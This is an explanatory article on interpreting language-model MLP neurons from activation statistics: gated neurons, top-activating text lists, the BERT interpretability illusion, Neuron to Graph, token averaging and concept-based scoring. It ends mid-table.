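# Interpreting Language Model Neurons from Their Activation Statistics

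## Neurons in a language model and what can be recorded about them

A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces one number for each piece of text the model processes. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons, and larger models have millions. Training determines what each neuron responds to, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it does. A common way is to run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's numbers and look for a pattern. One neuron may produce high values on French text, and another just after an opening bracket. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour.

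### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Language models process text as tokens, strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), *Understanding Large Language Models*, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The tokenizer gives each token an identification number, and the model looks up a vector for that number and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with information about both the animal and the sport, and lose the information about the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The MLP layer works on each token's vector separately.

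Neither layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after block $\ell$. This running vector is called the residual stream. Every step is an addition, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this allows researchers to split the computation into separate contributions. (The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer uses it.) After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a final step converts the scores into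 probabilities.

The MLP layer temporarily makes the vector much wider. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, every MLP layer expands the vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), and then shrinks it back to 1,600 for the addition. The 6,400 numbers just after the layer's nonlinear function are the activations of its neurons.

Some researchers use "neuron" more broadly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component's output, which gives each layer block of BERT 768 neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word only for values that come directly from an elementwise nonlinear function. Recent work on language models mostly follows this narrower usage.

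### Plain and gated neurons

A plain neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and applies an activation function $f$:

$$a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

The vector $x$ is the residual stream, $w_{\text{in}}$ holds the neuron's input weights and $b$ is a constant. The weighted sum is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as the weights, so a plain neuron detects one direction. The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. GELU, which equals $z\,\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, and Swish, which equals $z/(1+e^{-z})$, are smooth versions of ReLU. Both dip only slightly below zero for negative inputs (Swish never goes lower than about −0.28), so a plain neuron's activation can be strongly positive but never strongly negative.

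Most current open models use gated neurons instead. Llama-3 and Qwen3 have the SwiGLU type and Gemma-2 the closely related GeGLU, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) notes. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies two weighted sums:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

We call the two sums $g$, for the gate, and $u$, for the "up-projection", the usual name for multiplication by the $w_{\text{in}}$ weights. Only $g$ goes through Swish, and $u$ is unrestricted. When $g$ is well above zero, the product therefore has the same sign as $u$ and can be any size. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) also draws attention to the cases where $g$ is negative. Swish then gives a small negative number, so the activation has the opposite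 sign to $u$ and is usually weak.

Plots in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) show the result in a real model. Activations are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow, and the extreme values of both signs occur with a positive gate. A short derivation shows why the two signs may have little to do with each other. With the gate well open, Swish($g$) is close to $g$, so $a \approx gu$, and the product rule gives

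$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{in}}$$

When $g$ and $u$ are about equal in size and $u$ is positive, pushing the stream along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}$ raises the activation fastest. If $u$ is negative instead, pushing the stream along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}$ lowers the activation fastest. These two directions are perpendicular when the weight vectors have the same length. One gated neuron therefore behaves much like two detectors that share an output, so some researchers study its positive and negative poles separately.

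### What a neuron adds to the stream

Each neuron has a third weight vector, its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation, and the MLP layer adds up the products:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

The text determines only the size and sign of $a_i$, while the neuron's direction is the same on every token. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme.

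A neuron's output vector has the same length as the residual stream, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every vocabulary token. The neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens when its activation is positive and the lowest-scoring tokens when its activation is negative. This technique, called the logit lens, works on any vector in the stream. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) applies it to output vectors to find neurons connected with race and ethnicity.

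This example works through all the steps for a made-up neuron in a model whose stream has only three entries. Let $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 1, 1)$, $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0, -1)$ and $w_{\text{out}} = (0.1, -0.2, 0.3)$. On a token with stream vector $(2, 1, -1)$, the gate sum is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and the up sum is $2 + 1 = 3$. Swish(2) is 1.76, so the activation is $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$, and the neuron adds $5.28 \times (0.1, -0.2, 0.3)$, or about $(0.53, -1.06, 1.58)$, to the stream. The table shows this token and three others, which together cover every combination of signs for the gate and up sums. The last column is for a plain ReLU neuron with the same $w_{\text{in}}$ and no constant.

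| Token | Stream vector | $g$ | $u$ | Gated neuron | Plain neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 3 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 2) | 2 | −3 | −5.28 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −1, −2) | −2 | 3 | −0.72 | 3 |
| 4 | (−2, −1, 1) | −2 | −3 | 0.72 | 0 |

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with unembedding rows (0, −1, 2) for "river", (1, 0, 1) for "water", (2, 1, 0) for "door" and (−1, 1, −1) for "desert". The dot products of these rows with $w_{\text{out}}$ are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.6. On token 1 the neuron raises the score of "river" by $5.28 \times 0.8$, about 4.2, and lowers the score of "desert" by about 3.2. On token 2 it lowers the score of "river" and raises that of "desert".

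The arithmetic is exact only for a neuron in the last layer, and even there the final normalisation rescales the neuron's contribution. Later layers may transform what an earlier neuron adds before it affects a prediction. A newer readout, the J-lens, is meant to account for this. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that the J-lens applies a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that approximates the effect of the later layers, before the normalisation and unembedding.

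The text that activates a neuron can look quite different from what the neuron adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other about the Gospel writer. It does this through its negative pole, by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

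### The table of activations

Recording every neuron's activation on every token of a dataset produces a large table with tokens as rows and neurons as columns. Sajjad and colleagues define the object of study this way, representing each neuron by its vector of activations over a dataset, which is one column of the table. Nearly all methods that infer a neuron's role from statistics start from this column or a summary of it.

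The last two columns of the small table above illustrate how these summary statistics behave. The gated neuron has a maximum of 5.28 and a minimum of −5.28. Its average is zero, although it changed the stream strongly on half of the tokens, because its positive and negative values cancel. The plain neuron averages 1.5. Activation frequency is the share of tokens above some threshold. With a threshold of 1, it is 25% for the gated neuron and 50% for the plain one. With a threshold of 0.5, the gated neuron also reaches 50%, so a frequency is hard to interpret without its threshold. The correlation between the columns is 0.61, so the neurons tend to rise together, but this doesn't show that they do the same thing, and on token 3 they have opposite signs.

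Quantiles show where a value ranks within the column. The 97th percentile, for example, is the value that 97% of the tokens fall below. Quantiles are useful because neurons differ in scale and because the highest and lowest values in a column seem to matter most. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that neurons in a Qwen model exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd.

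Researchers rarely save every neuron's activation on every token, because twenty million tokens and a single layer of 6,400 neurons make 128 billion entries. They decide in advance what to save, which limits what they can find later. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) use the 100 vocabulary tokens that activate each GPT-2 XL neuron most strongly on average. This record is compact, but averaging over all occurrences of a token removes the context. A neuron that responds moderately to every "bank" can have the same average for that token as one that responds strongly, but only to river banks.

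Gerstner and Schütze (2026) stored more information about each neuron in *GLUScope*. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with public training data, on 45,734 texts totaling slightly more than 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred. Within each combination, they stored averages and the 16 most extreme texts for both the activation and the quantities used to compute it.

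One neuron in the model's last layer shows why this is useful. Its output vector lies close to the unembedding row for "again", while both sets of input weights point roughly the opposite way, towards "minus again". From the weights alone, Gerstner and Schütze expected $g$ and $u$ to have the same sign most of the time and the activation to be positive. Instead, $g$ was positive and $u$ negative on 67.7% of tokens, so the neuron subtracted its output vector. The texts with the largest of these activations mostly had an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" as the next token. On the 17.34% of tokens where $g$ and $u$ were both negative, the strongest examples often had "again" as the right continuation, as after "once". This makes sense given the weights, because when the stream already points towards "again", $g$ and $u$ are both negative, their product is positive, and the neuron pushes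 the stream further in that direction. But a negative gate keeps these activations small, so an ordinary list of the highest and lowest values would have missed them. The example shows that a real regularity can occur far from the largest activations, though a single neuron with patterns that two people judged by eye is little evidence of how common such cases are.

### Why single neurons, and why they may mislead

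A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described along any set of axes, so we need a reason to expect the neurons' own axes to mean something. There is little reason to expect this of the residual stream's axes, because the model computes the same thing if we rotate them and rotate every connected matrix in the same way. No single entry of the stream therefore has a special status, apart from possible quirks of the training algorithm, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes.

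An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with input sums (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In a gated layer, the multiplication has the same effect because it pairs each gate with one particular up sum. Barez and colleagues call the neuron axes in such layers a privileged basis. Because the nonlinearity acts along these axes, neurons are a natural unit of analysis, unlike arbitrary directions.

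A neuron need not have only one meaning. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour for each of the concepts. Tigges and colleagues stress that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends heavily on what one takes to be a single concept. The "John" neuron is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but not if judged by what it adds to the stream in those two cases.

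The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second neuron then helps represent two concepts, with opposite signs. When only the second concept is present, its dot product with the first concept's direction is −0.5, a false signal that ReLU would remove. Concepts interfere when they occur together, so superposition works best when concepts are rare. With thousands of neurons, there can be far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons, and any two of them interfere only slightly.

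Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, although superposition would produce them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains that one neuron is enough to demonstrate polysemanticity, whereas superposition is a property of a whole layer, and establishing it requires counting more features (directions in activation space that each stand for one concept) than neurons. In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), clean and polysemantic neurons formed side by side in one layer, much as they do in real models. This similarity suggests that real models use superposition but does not establish it. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose without any shortage of neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known evidence,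 and that most apparent mixtures are related meanings that branched off from one another as the neuron developed during training.

### The approaches by what they examine

Pichat and colleagues divide methods for explaining networks into "macroscopic" and "microscopic" ones. Macroscopic methods compare a model's inputs with its outputs. A researcher may delete or negate a word in the prompt and see how the prediction changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each input token. These methods require relatively little computation and show which parts of the input mattered, but not how the model used them.

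Microscopic methods examine a model's intermediate states. Because neurons are hard to read, some researchers train models with a different activation function, such as SoLU, in the hope of getting clearer neurons, but this doesn't help with models that already exist. Others split an existing model's activations into sums of simpler parts, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and expresses each activation vector using a few of them. Circuit research studies how connected components jointly produce a particular output. These components can be attention heads, learned features or MLP neurons, which Arora, Wu and colleagues use in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

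Pichat and colleagues place their study in the remaining group, the statistical analysis of activations over a dataset. Sajjad and colleagues call these methods "corpus-based" and note that researchers can start from a neuron and look for the concept it responds to, or start from a concept and look for the neurons that respond to it. Either way, the result is a co-occurrence between activations and text. It summarises a neuron over many examples, which a single prompt can't do, but it doesn't establish that the model's predictions depend on the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze think studies of what activates a neuron may be the most common kind of neuron analysis. In the simplest of these studies, researchers sort one column of the table and read the texts at the top.

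## Reading the texts that activate a neuron most

### The procedure

The researcher runs a large corpus of text through the model and keeps a list for each neuron of the passages with the highest activations so far. A new passage enters the list only if it activates the neuron more than the weakest passage there, so the researcher doesn't have to store every activation. At the end, the researcher displays each listed passage with its tokens shaded by activation and looks for something the shaded tokens have in common.

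*Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes collecting the texts that most activate each of the 458,752 neurons in a modern model. The run used 4 million segments of 128 tokens, sampled at random from a dataset of about 10 billion tokens. For each neuron, it kept the 32 segments with the highest activation on their 96th token, so a reader has 95 tokens of context before that token and 32 after it. This produced almost 15 million listed passages, far more than people can read.

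In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had people read the lists for ten randomly chosen neurons per layer, in a model with 16 layers and 65,536 neurons. They ran the model on every sentence of its training data and gave the 25 highest-scoring passages for each of these neurons to a graduate student in language processing. The student had to describe every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages and classify it as "shallow" (such as a repeated word) or "semantic" (such as a shared topic).

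The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One first-layer neuron's passages all ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, where one neuron's passages were about television shows but shared no wording. To test this difference, Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from the top 50 passages of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token affected the activation less in upper layers than in lower ones, which is consistent with upper neurons depending less on the exact final word.

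They also checked whether the token that came next in each neuron's top passage was the token that the neuron's output vector promotes most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the share rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%. Requiring an exact match on one token out of some 270,000 is very strict, but the low match rates fit the earlier point that a neuron's input and output can look quite different.

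The figure of 3.6 patterns is harder to interpret because only one person read each list, and another reader might have merged two patterns or split one. Geva and colleagues also assumed that three of 25 random sentences would rarely share a pattern, but did not measure how often people find such patterns in random sentences.

### Choices that change the list

A list can contain only texts from the corpus. A neuron that responds to Swedish will look inactive or meaningless on a corpus of English novels. Geva and colleagues used the training data because they assumed that a neuron's patterns originate there. Researchers can't do this for most open models because the developers have not released the training data.

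Context length matters because some neurons respond to things far back in the text. A researcher who feeds the model one sentence at a time, as Geva and colleagues did, can't discover that a neuron detects phrases repeated from the previous page. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how much context neurons need in a six-layer model by removing earlier tokens one after another. Neurons in later layers needed much more context on average to reach their full activation, so short passages are most likely to misrepresent those neurons.

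A single document can also fill the whole list. If a web page repeats a legal notice fifty times, a neuron that responds to the notice may have fifty near-identical top passages. To prevent this, Gerstner and Schütze included each text at most once in each list of 16, even when several of its tokens had very high activations. This makes the list more varied, but it no longer contains the 16 highest activations.

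In gated models, the researcher also has to decide whether to make separate lists for different signs. The "again" neuron's highest positive activations occur when $g$ and $u$ are both positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern there. The strongest was on "door" before "often", and the next was on the end of "volcanoes" before "body". Someone who read only this list would have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

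The last choice is whether to also read texts with lower activations, as some tools allow. For example, the neuron viewer in Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for small models, shows examples from several ranges, from the top 0.1% of activations to the bottom 50%. The clearest examples of differences between ranges come from image models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports a neuron that activates most strongly on snow scenes and more weakly on dogs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found signs of a bias that the model was known to have learned in images from the middle of the activation range, but not in those with the highest activations.

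### What twenty examples leave out

Suppose a neuron fires, meaning its activation exceeds some threshold, on 1% of the tokens in a 10-million-token corpus. It fires 100,000 times, and a list of 20 examples covers 0.02% of these firings.

The 20 most extreme firings can leave out a very common pattern, because a pattern can be common without ever producing an extreme value. The small number alone would not be a serious problem. If the researcher drew 20 firings at random, a pattern that accounts for a tenth of the neuron's firings would be missing from the sample with a probability of only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%.

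Suppose a neuron fires on two patterns. Ordinary legal language causes 90,000 of its firings, with an average activation of 2, and the names of judges cause the other 10,000, with an average of 3. Activations in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 20 of the activations on judges' names exceed 4.44, which is 2.88 standard deviations above their average. For legal language, 4.44 is 4.88 standard deviations above the average, so the expected number of firings above it is only about 0.05. The top 20 texts will therefore almost always contain only judges' names, although these cause a tenth of the firings. Among activations near 2.5, nine out of ten come from legal language.

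Sampling from lower activation ranges helps, although weak activations are noisier and have less effect on the model. A larger corpus doesn't help, because with a billion tokens the top 20 places cover 0.0002% of the firings, and the cutoff moves further into the tail, where legal language is even rarer.

Even a description that fits every firing may be too broad. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers, and precision is the share of text fitting the description on which the neuron fires. "Legal text" has perfect recall for the made-up neuron, but its precision is low if the neuron is silent on most legal text. A list of top passages can't reveal this because it leaves out the text on which the neuron is silent. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes studies that ask people whether a description matches the top inputs, because this tests only recall and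 ignores lower activations. It recommends measuring the correlation between description and activation across all inputs instead.

*NeuronScope* (2026) partly solves this problem by keeping several candidate patterns from the usual top passages instead of merging them into one description. This helps when several patterns activate the neuron near the top of its range. It would not help with the made-up neuron, because legal language never appears in that neuron's top passages.

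### An illusion that depends on the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the texts that activate a neuron most can form a clear pattern that disappears when the corpus changes. BERT is a Google model that produces vectors for a text instead of continuing it. It places a marker token before each sentence. The researchers used the marker's vector after the last layer to represent the sentence, and called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron. These entries are not hidden units of an MLP layer, so the results may not fully carry over to those units.

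They ranked 624,712 sentences from four datasets:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

Neuron 221 is their main example. The Quora questions with the highest values were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as the announcement of talks about a football stadium. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects out of pockets and bags. A reader who saw only one of these lists could confidently describe the neuron, but the three descriptions would have nothing obvious in common.

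To find out how general this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. A set contained either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. A random direction is a vector with arbitrary entries that the researchers used in place of a neuron's axis. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

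| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Top-ranked sentences clearly had more in common than random sentences, so the annotators were not just imagining the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, a rough 95% interval for the difference between neurons and random directions extends about 20 percentage points either way. The study therefore rules out a very large advantage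 for neurons, but not a moderate one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, the first being that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence vector came from, so the four datasets occupy different regions of the space. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. For most combinations of a neuron and two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so a top-ten list from the merged datasets would often have left one of them out.

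The second cause is that BERT places sentences with similar content close together. If one question about song lyrics is extreme in some direction, its neighbours probably are too, so the list seems to be about songs even if the direction has nothing to do with them. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one, a statistically reliable difference. But both scores are very low, so this is better evidence that clustering contributes than that it is the main cause.

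Unusual sentences made the lists more repetitive. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Yet the illusion remained when the researchers removed these questions.

The third cause is the annotators themselves. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25.

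Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some directions have a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences by a neuron's value, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this held in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance if the datasets were independent. They call the stable cases "global concepts" and use "dataset-level concepts" for those that hold in only one dataset. A list of ten sentences is a poor way to find either kind, because each sentence involves many concepts and the ten may share a different one.

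The comparison with random directions may not carry over to MLP neurons. BERT's last-layer vector is more like the residual stream than a layer of hidden units, so we would expect its entries to behave much like random directions. We wouldn't expect this of MLP neurons, because their axes form a privileged basis. The problem with the corpus applies to both, since any unit can have different top texts in different datasets. A second corpus is therefore a useful check on any description.

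### Turning top texts into a graph

Neuron to Graph (N2G) replaces the human reader with a procedure whose result researchers can test. Foote and colleagues applied it to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model with the SoLU activation function. They chose this model because its neurons tend to be easier to interpret. For each neuron, they took the 20 training texts that activate it most from Neuroscope, a website that displays these texts. The method has four steps.

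1. **Pruning.** The program finds the token with the highest activation in the text, called the pivot. Starting from the pivot alone, it adds earlier tokens one by one until the neuron reaches at least half of its original activation, and then discards everything before that point.
2. **Measuring importance.** It replaces each remaining context token with a blank padding token and measures how far the activation on the pivot falls. A large fall means that the token matters.
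3. **Substitution.** DistilBERT, a small language model, suggests other words for the important tokens. The program runs the new texts through the original model and keeps those whose activation is more than half that of the text they came from.
4. **Building the graph.** The program stores each text as a path that runs backwards from the pivot. Important context tokens keep their identity, and unimportant ones become wildcards that match anything. The end of the path holds the activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum.

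To predict the activation on a new token, the program looks for a path that begins with this token and matches the text before it. If several paths match, it uses the highest of their stored activations, and if none match, it predicts zero. The graph can also show that a neuron responds to separate patterns. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, one for a Dutch phrase, one for an English phrase about something "over the top" and one for a Swedish phrase.

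Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of the 20 texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted activations above half the maximum as firings. For comparison, they built two simple tables from the same texts. One stores the highest activation seen on each token, regardless of context, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match. The F1 score in the table below is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed for each neuron and then averaged.

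| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | F1, single-token table | F1, five-token table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G does better than both tables in every layer, but its precision falls quickly with depth. In the last layer, more than 60% of the predicted firings are wrong on average. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons responding to abstract themes that many different words can express. A graph of exact tokens can represent a theme like "reptiles" only by listing the words it was built from.

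The test also favours high scores because its ten texts are top texts too. It contains few firings from parts of the corpus where the neuron is only moderately active, and each text has at least one very strong activation, whereas most ordinary text has none. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary text, which offers more chances for false alarms. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) later removed part of this bias when applying an improved N2G to learned features instead of neurons. It used up to 16 randomly chosen nonzero activations to build each graph and another 16 to measure recall.

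The graphs are useful even when incomplete, because a program can search them. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appears as both context and pivot, and found a neuron that responds to almost any repeated sequence. Someone reading 20 seemingly unrelated passages could easily overlook this pattern. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor.

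### Averaging over a token's occurrences

Researchers can rank vocabulary tokens instead of passages. In *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each of the 12,800 neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. The activations came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron. Pichat and colleagues thought OpenAI had focused on too few top passages to show the range of what a neuron responds to.

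They sorted the 100 tokens by average activation and measured how similar each token was to the next, using the cosine similarity of the two tokens' input embeddings (the vectors the model looks up before its first layer). A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Their first study, *Neuropsychology of AI*, found little connection between similar activation and similar meaning. Neighbours in the list had an average cosine similarity of 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. Neighbours whose activations matched to two decimal places were no more alike, at 0.375 and 0.406. One neuron in the second layer responded to sweets, alcohol and tobacco but also to European countries. Its average activation was 2.25 for both "vanilla" and "Switzerland".

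The second study found that tokens become more alike towards the top of the list. Pichat and colleagues compared the 21 lowest pairs among the 100 tokens with the 21 highest. The average cosine rose from 0.364 to 0.417 in the first layer, and from 0.393 to 0.459 in the second. It rose in 76% and 82% of the neurons, but the difference was statistically significant in only 30% and 37%. The increase was slow over most of the list and steep over the last 20 ranks. Someone who reads only the top tokens will therefore tend to think a neuron is more unified than it is, although the average effect is small.

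Pichat and colleagues attribute the increase to the way a neuron adds up its inputs. They propose that a neuron combines several themes from neurons in the layer before, so a token that fits one theme gets a moderate activation, and the few kinds of token that fit several at once get a very high one. Their follow-up on the second layer, *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, represented each theme by the tokens that a neuron shares with one of its strongly connected predecessors. In 78% of 614 neurons, the ten most activated tokens were closer to these themes than the ten least activated, by 0.027 on average. Correlations between activation rank and closeness reached 0.78 to 0.85, but only after the researchers averaged 612 neurons into one, which removes most of the variation between them.

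This explanation is incomplete, because the same increase occurs in the first layer, where there are no earlier MLP neurons. Geometry may account for part of it. A neuron in the first layer reads a vector that still resembles the token's input embedding, and its activation is high when this vector points along the input weights, so tokens that activate it strongly tend to resemble each other. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.3 with the weights and are otherwise unrelated, their expected cosine with each other is $0.3^2$, or 0.09. If each has a cosine of 0.5, it is 0.25. Measuring similarity with input embeddings therefore produces some of the increase by itself. Pichat and colleagues repeated the analysis with three embedding models from other developers, and the increase remained, so geometry in GPT-2 XL's own embeddings is probably not the only cause.

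Another weakness of input embeddings as a measure of meaning is that each token has the same embedding in every context, and many tokens are only fragments of words. The list for the neuron with the sweets and countries includes "isky" and "tizerland", presumably from "whisky" and "Switzerland". A reader can see that these belong with the other drinks and countries, but their embeddings may be far from those of the whole words, which would make the list appear more mixed than it is.

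Averaging a token's activations discards context, as Pichat and colleagues acknowledge, and this can also keep a token off the list. For example, OpenAI describes a neuron that fires on "together" only after "get", so all the other occurrences of "together" lower the token's average. Conversely, a few unusual occurrences can give a rare token a high average. These errors are probably less common in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, where neurons respond mostly to particular words, than in the other 46, which these studies did not examine.

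## Comparing a neuron's activations with labelled concepts

A researcher can also start with a concept and search for neurons that respond to it. This requires text in which every token or passage has a label, such as "noun" or "not a noun". The researcher runs the model over the text and looks for neurons whose activations differ between the labels. Because much of the text lacks the concept, the researcher can count how often a neuron activates when the concept is absent, which a list of the passages that activate it most can't show. However, the search finds only concepts that someone has thought of and labelled.

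### Four ways to score a neuron

The simplest score is the difference of means, which is a neuron's average activation on tokens with the concept minus its average on all other tokens. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranks neurons this way. For an attribute with several values, such as tense, its score is the sum of the absolute differences in average activation between every pair of values.

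Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. It is the number of tokens that both have the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both. Average precision needs no threshold. The researcher sorts all tokens by activation, from highest to lowest, and at each token with the concept calculates the share of tokens so far that have it. Average precision is the mean of these shares, and it equals 1 if all the tokens with the concept come first.

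A linear probe considers many neurons together. It is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight $\theta_i$, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the token has the concept. Researchers then rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. While training the probe, they usually add a penalty for large weights:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{label}_t) + \lambda_1 \sum_i |\theta_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

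The $\lambda_1$ term, or L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero and tends to keep only one neuron from a group that carries the same information. The $\lambda_2$ term, or L2 penalty, spreads the weight over the whole group. Combining the two penalties is called elastic net.

These scores can rank the same neurons differently. The table shows the activations of three made-up neurons on four nouns and four other words, in the same order for each neuron.

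| Neuron | Nouns | Other words | Difference of means | Average precision | IoU, threshold 0.5 | IoU, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5, 5.5, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
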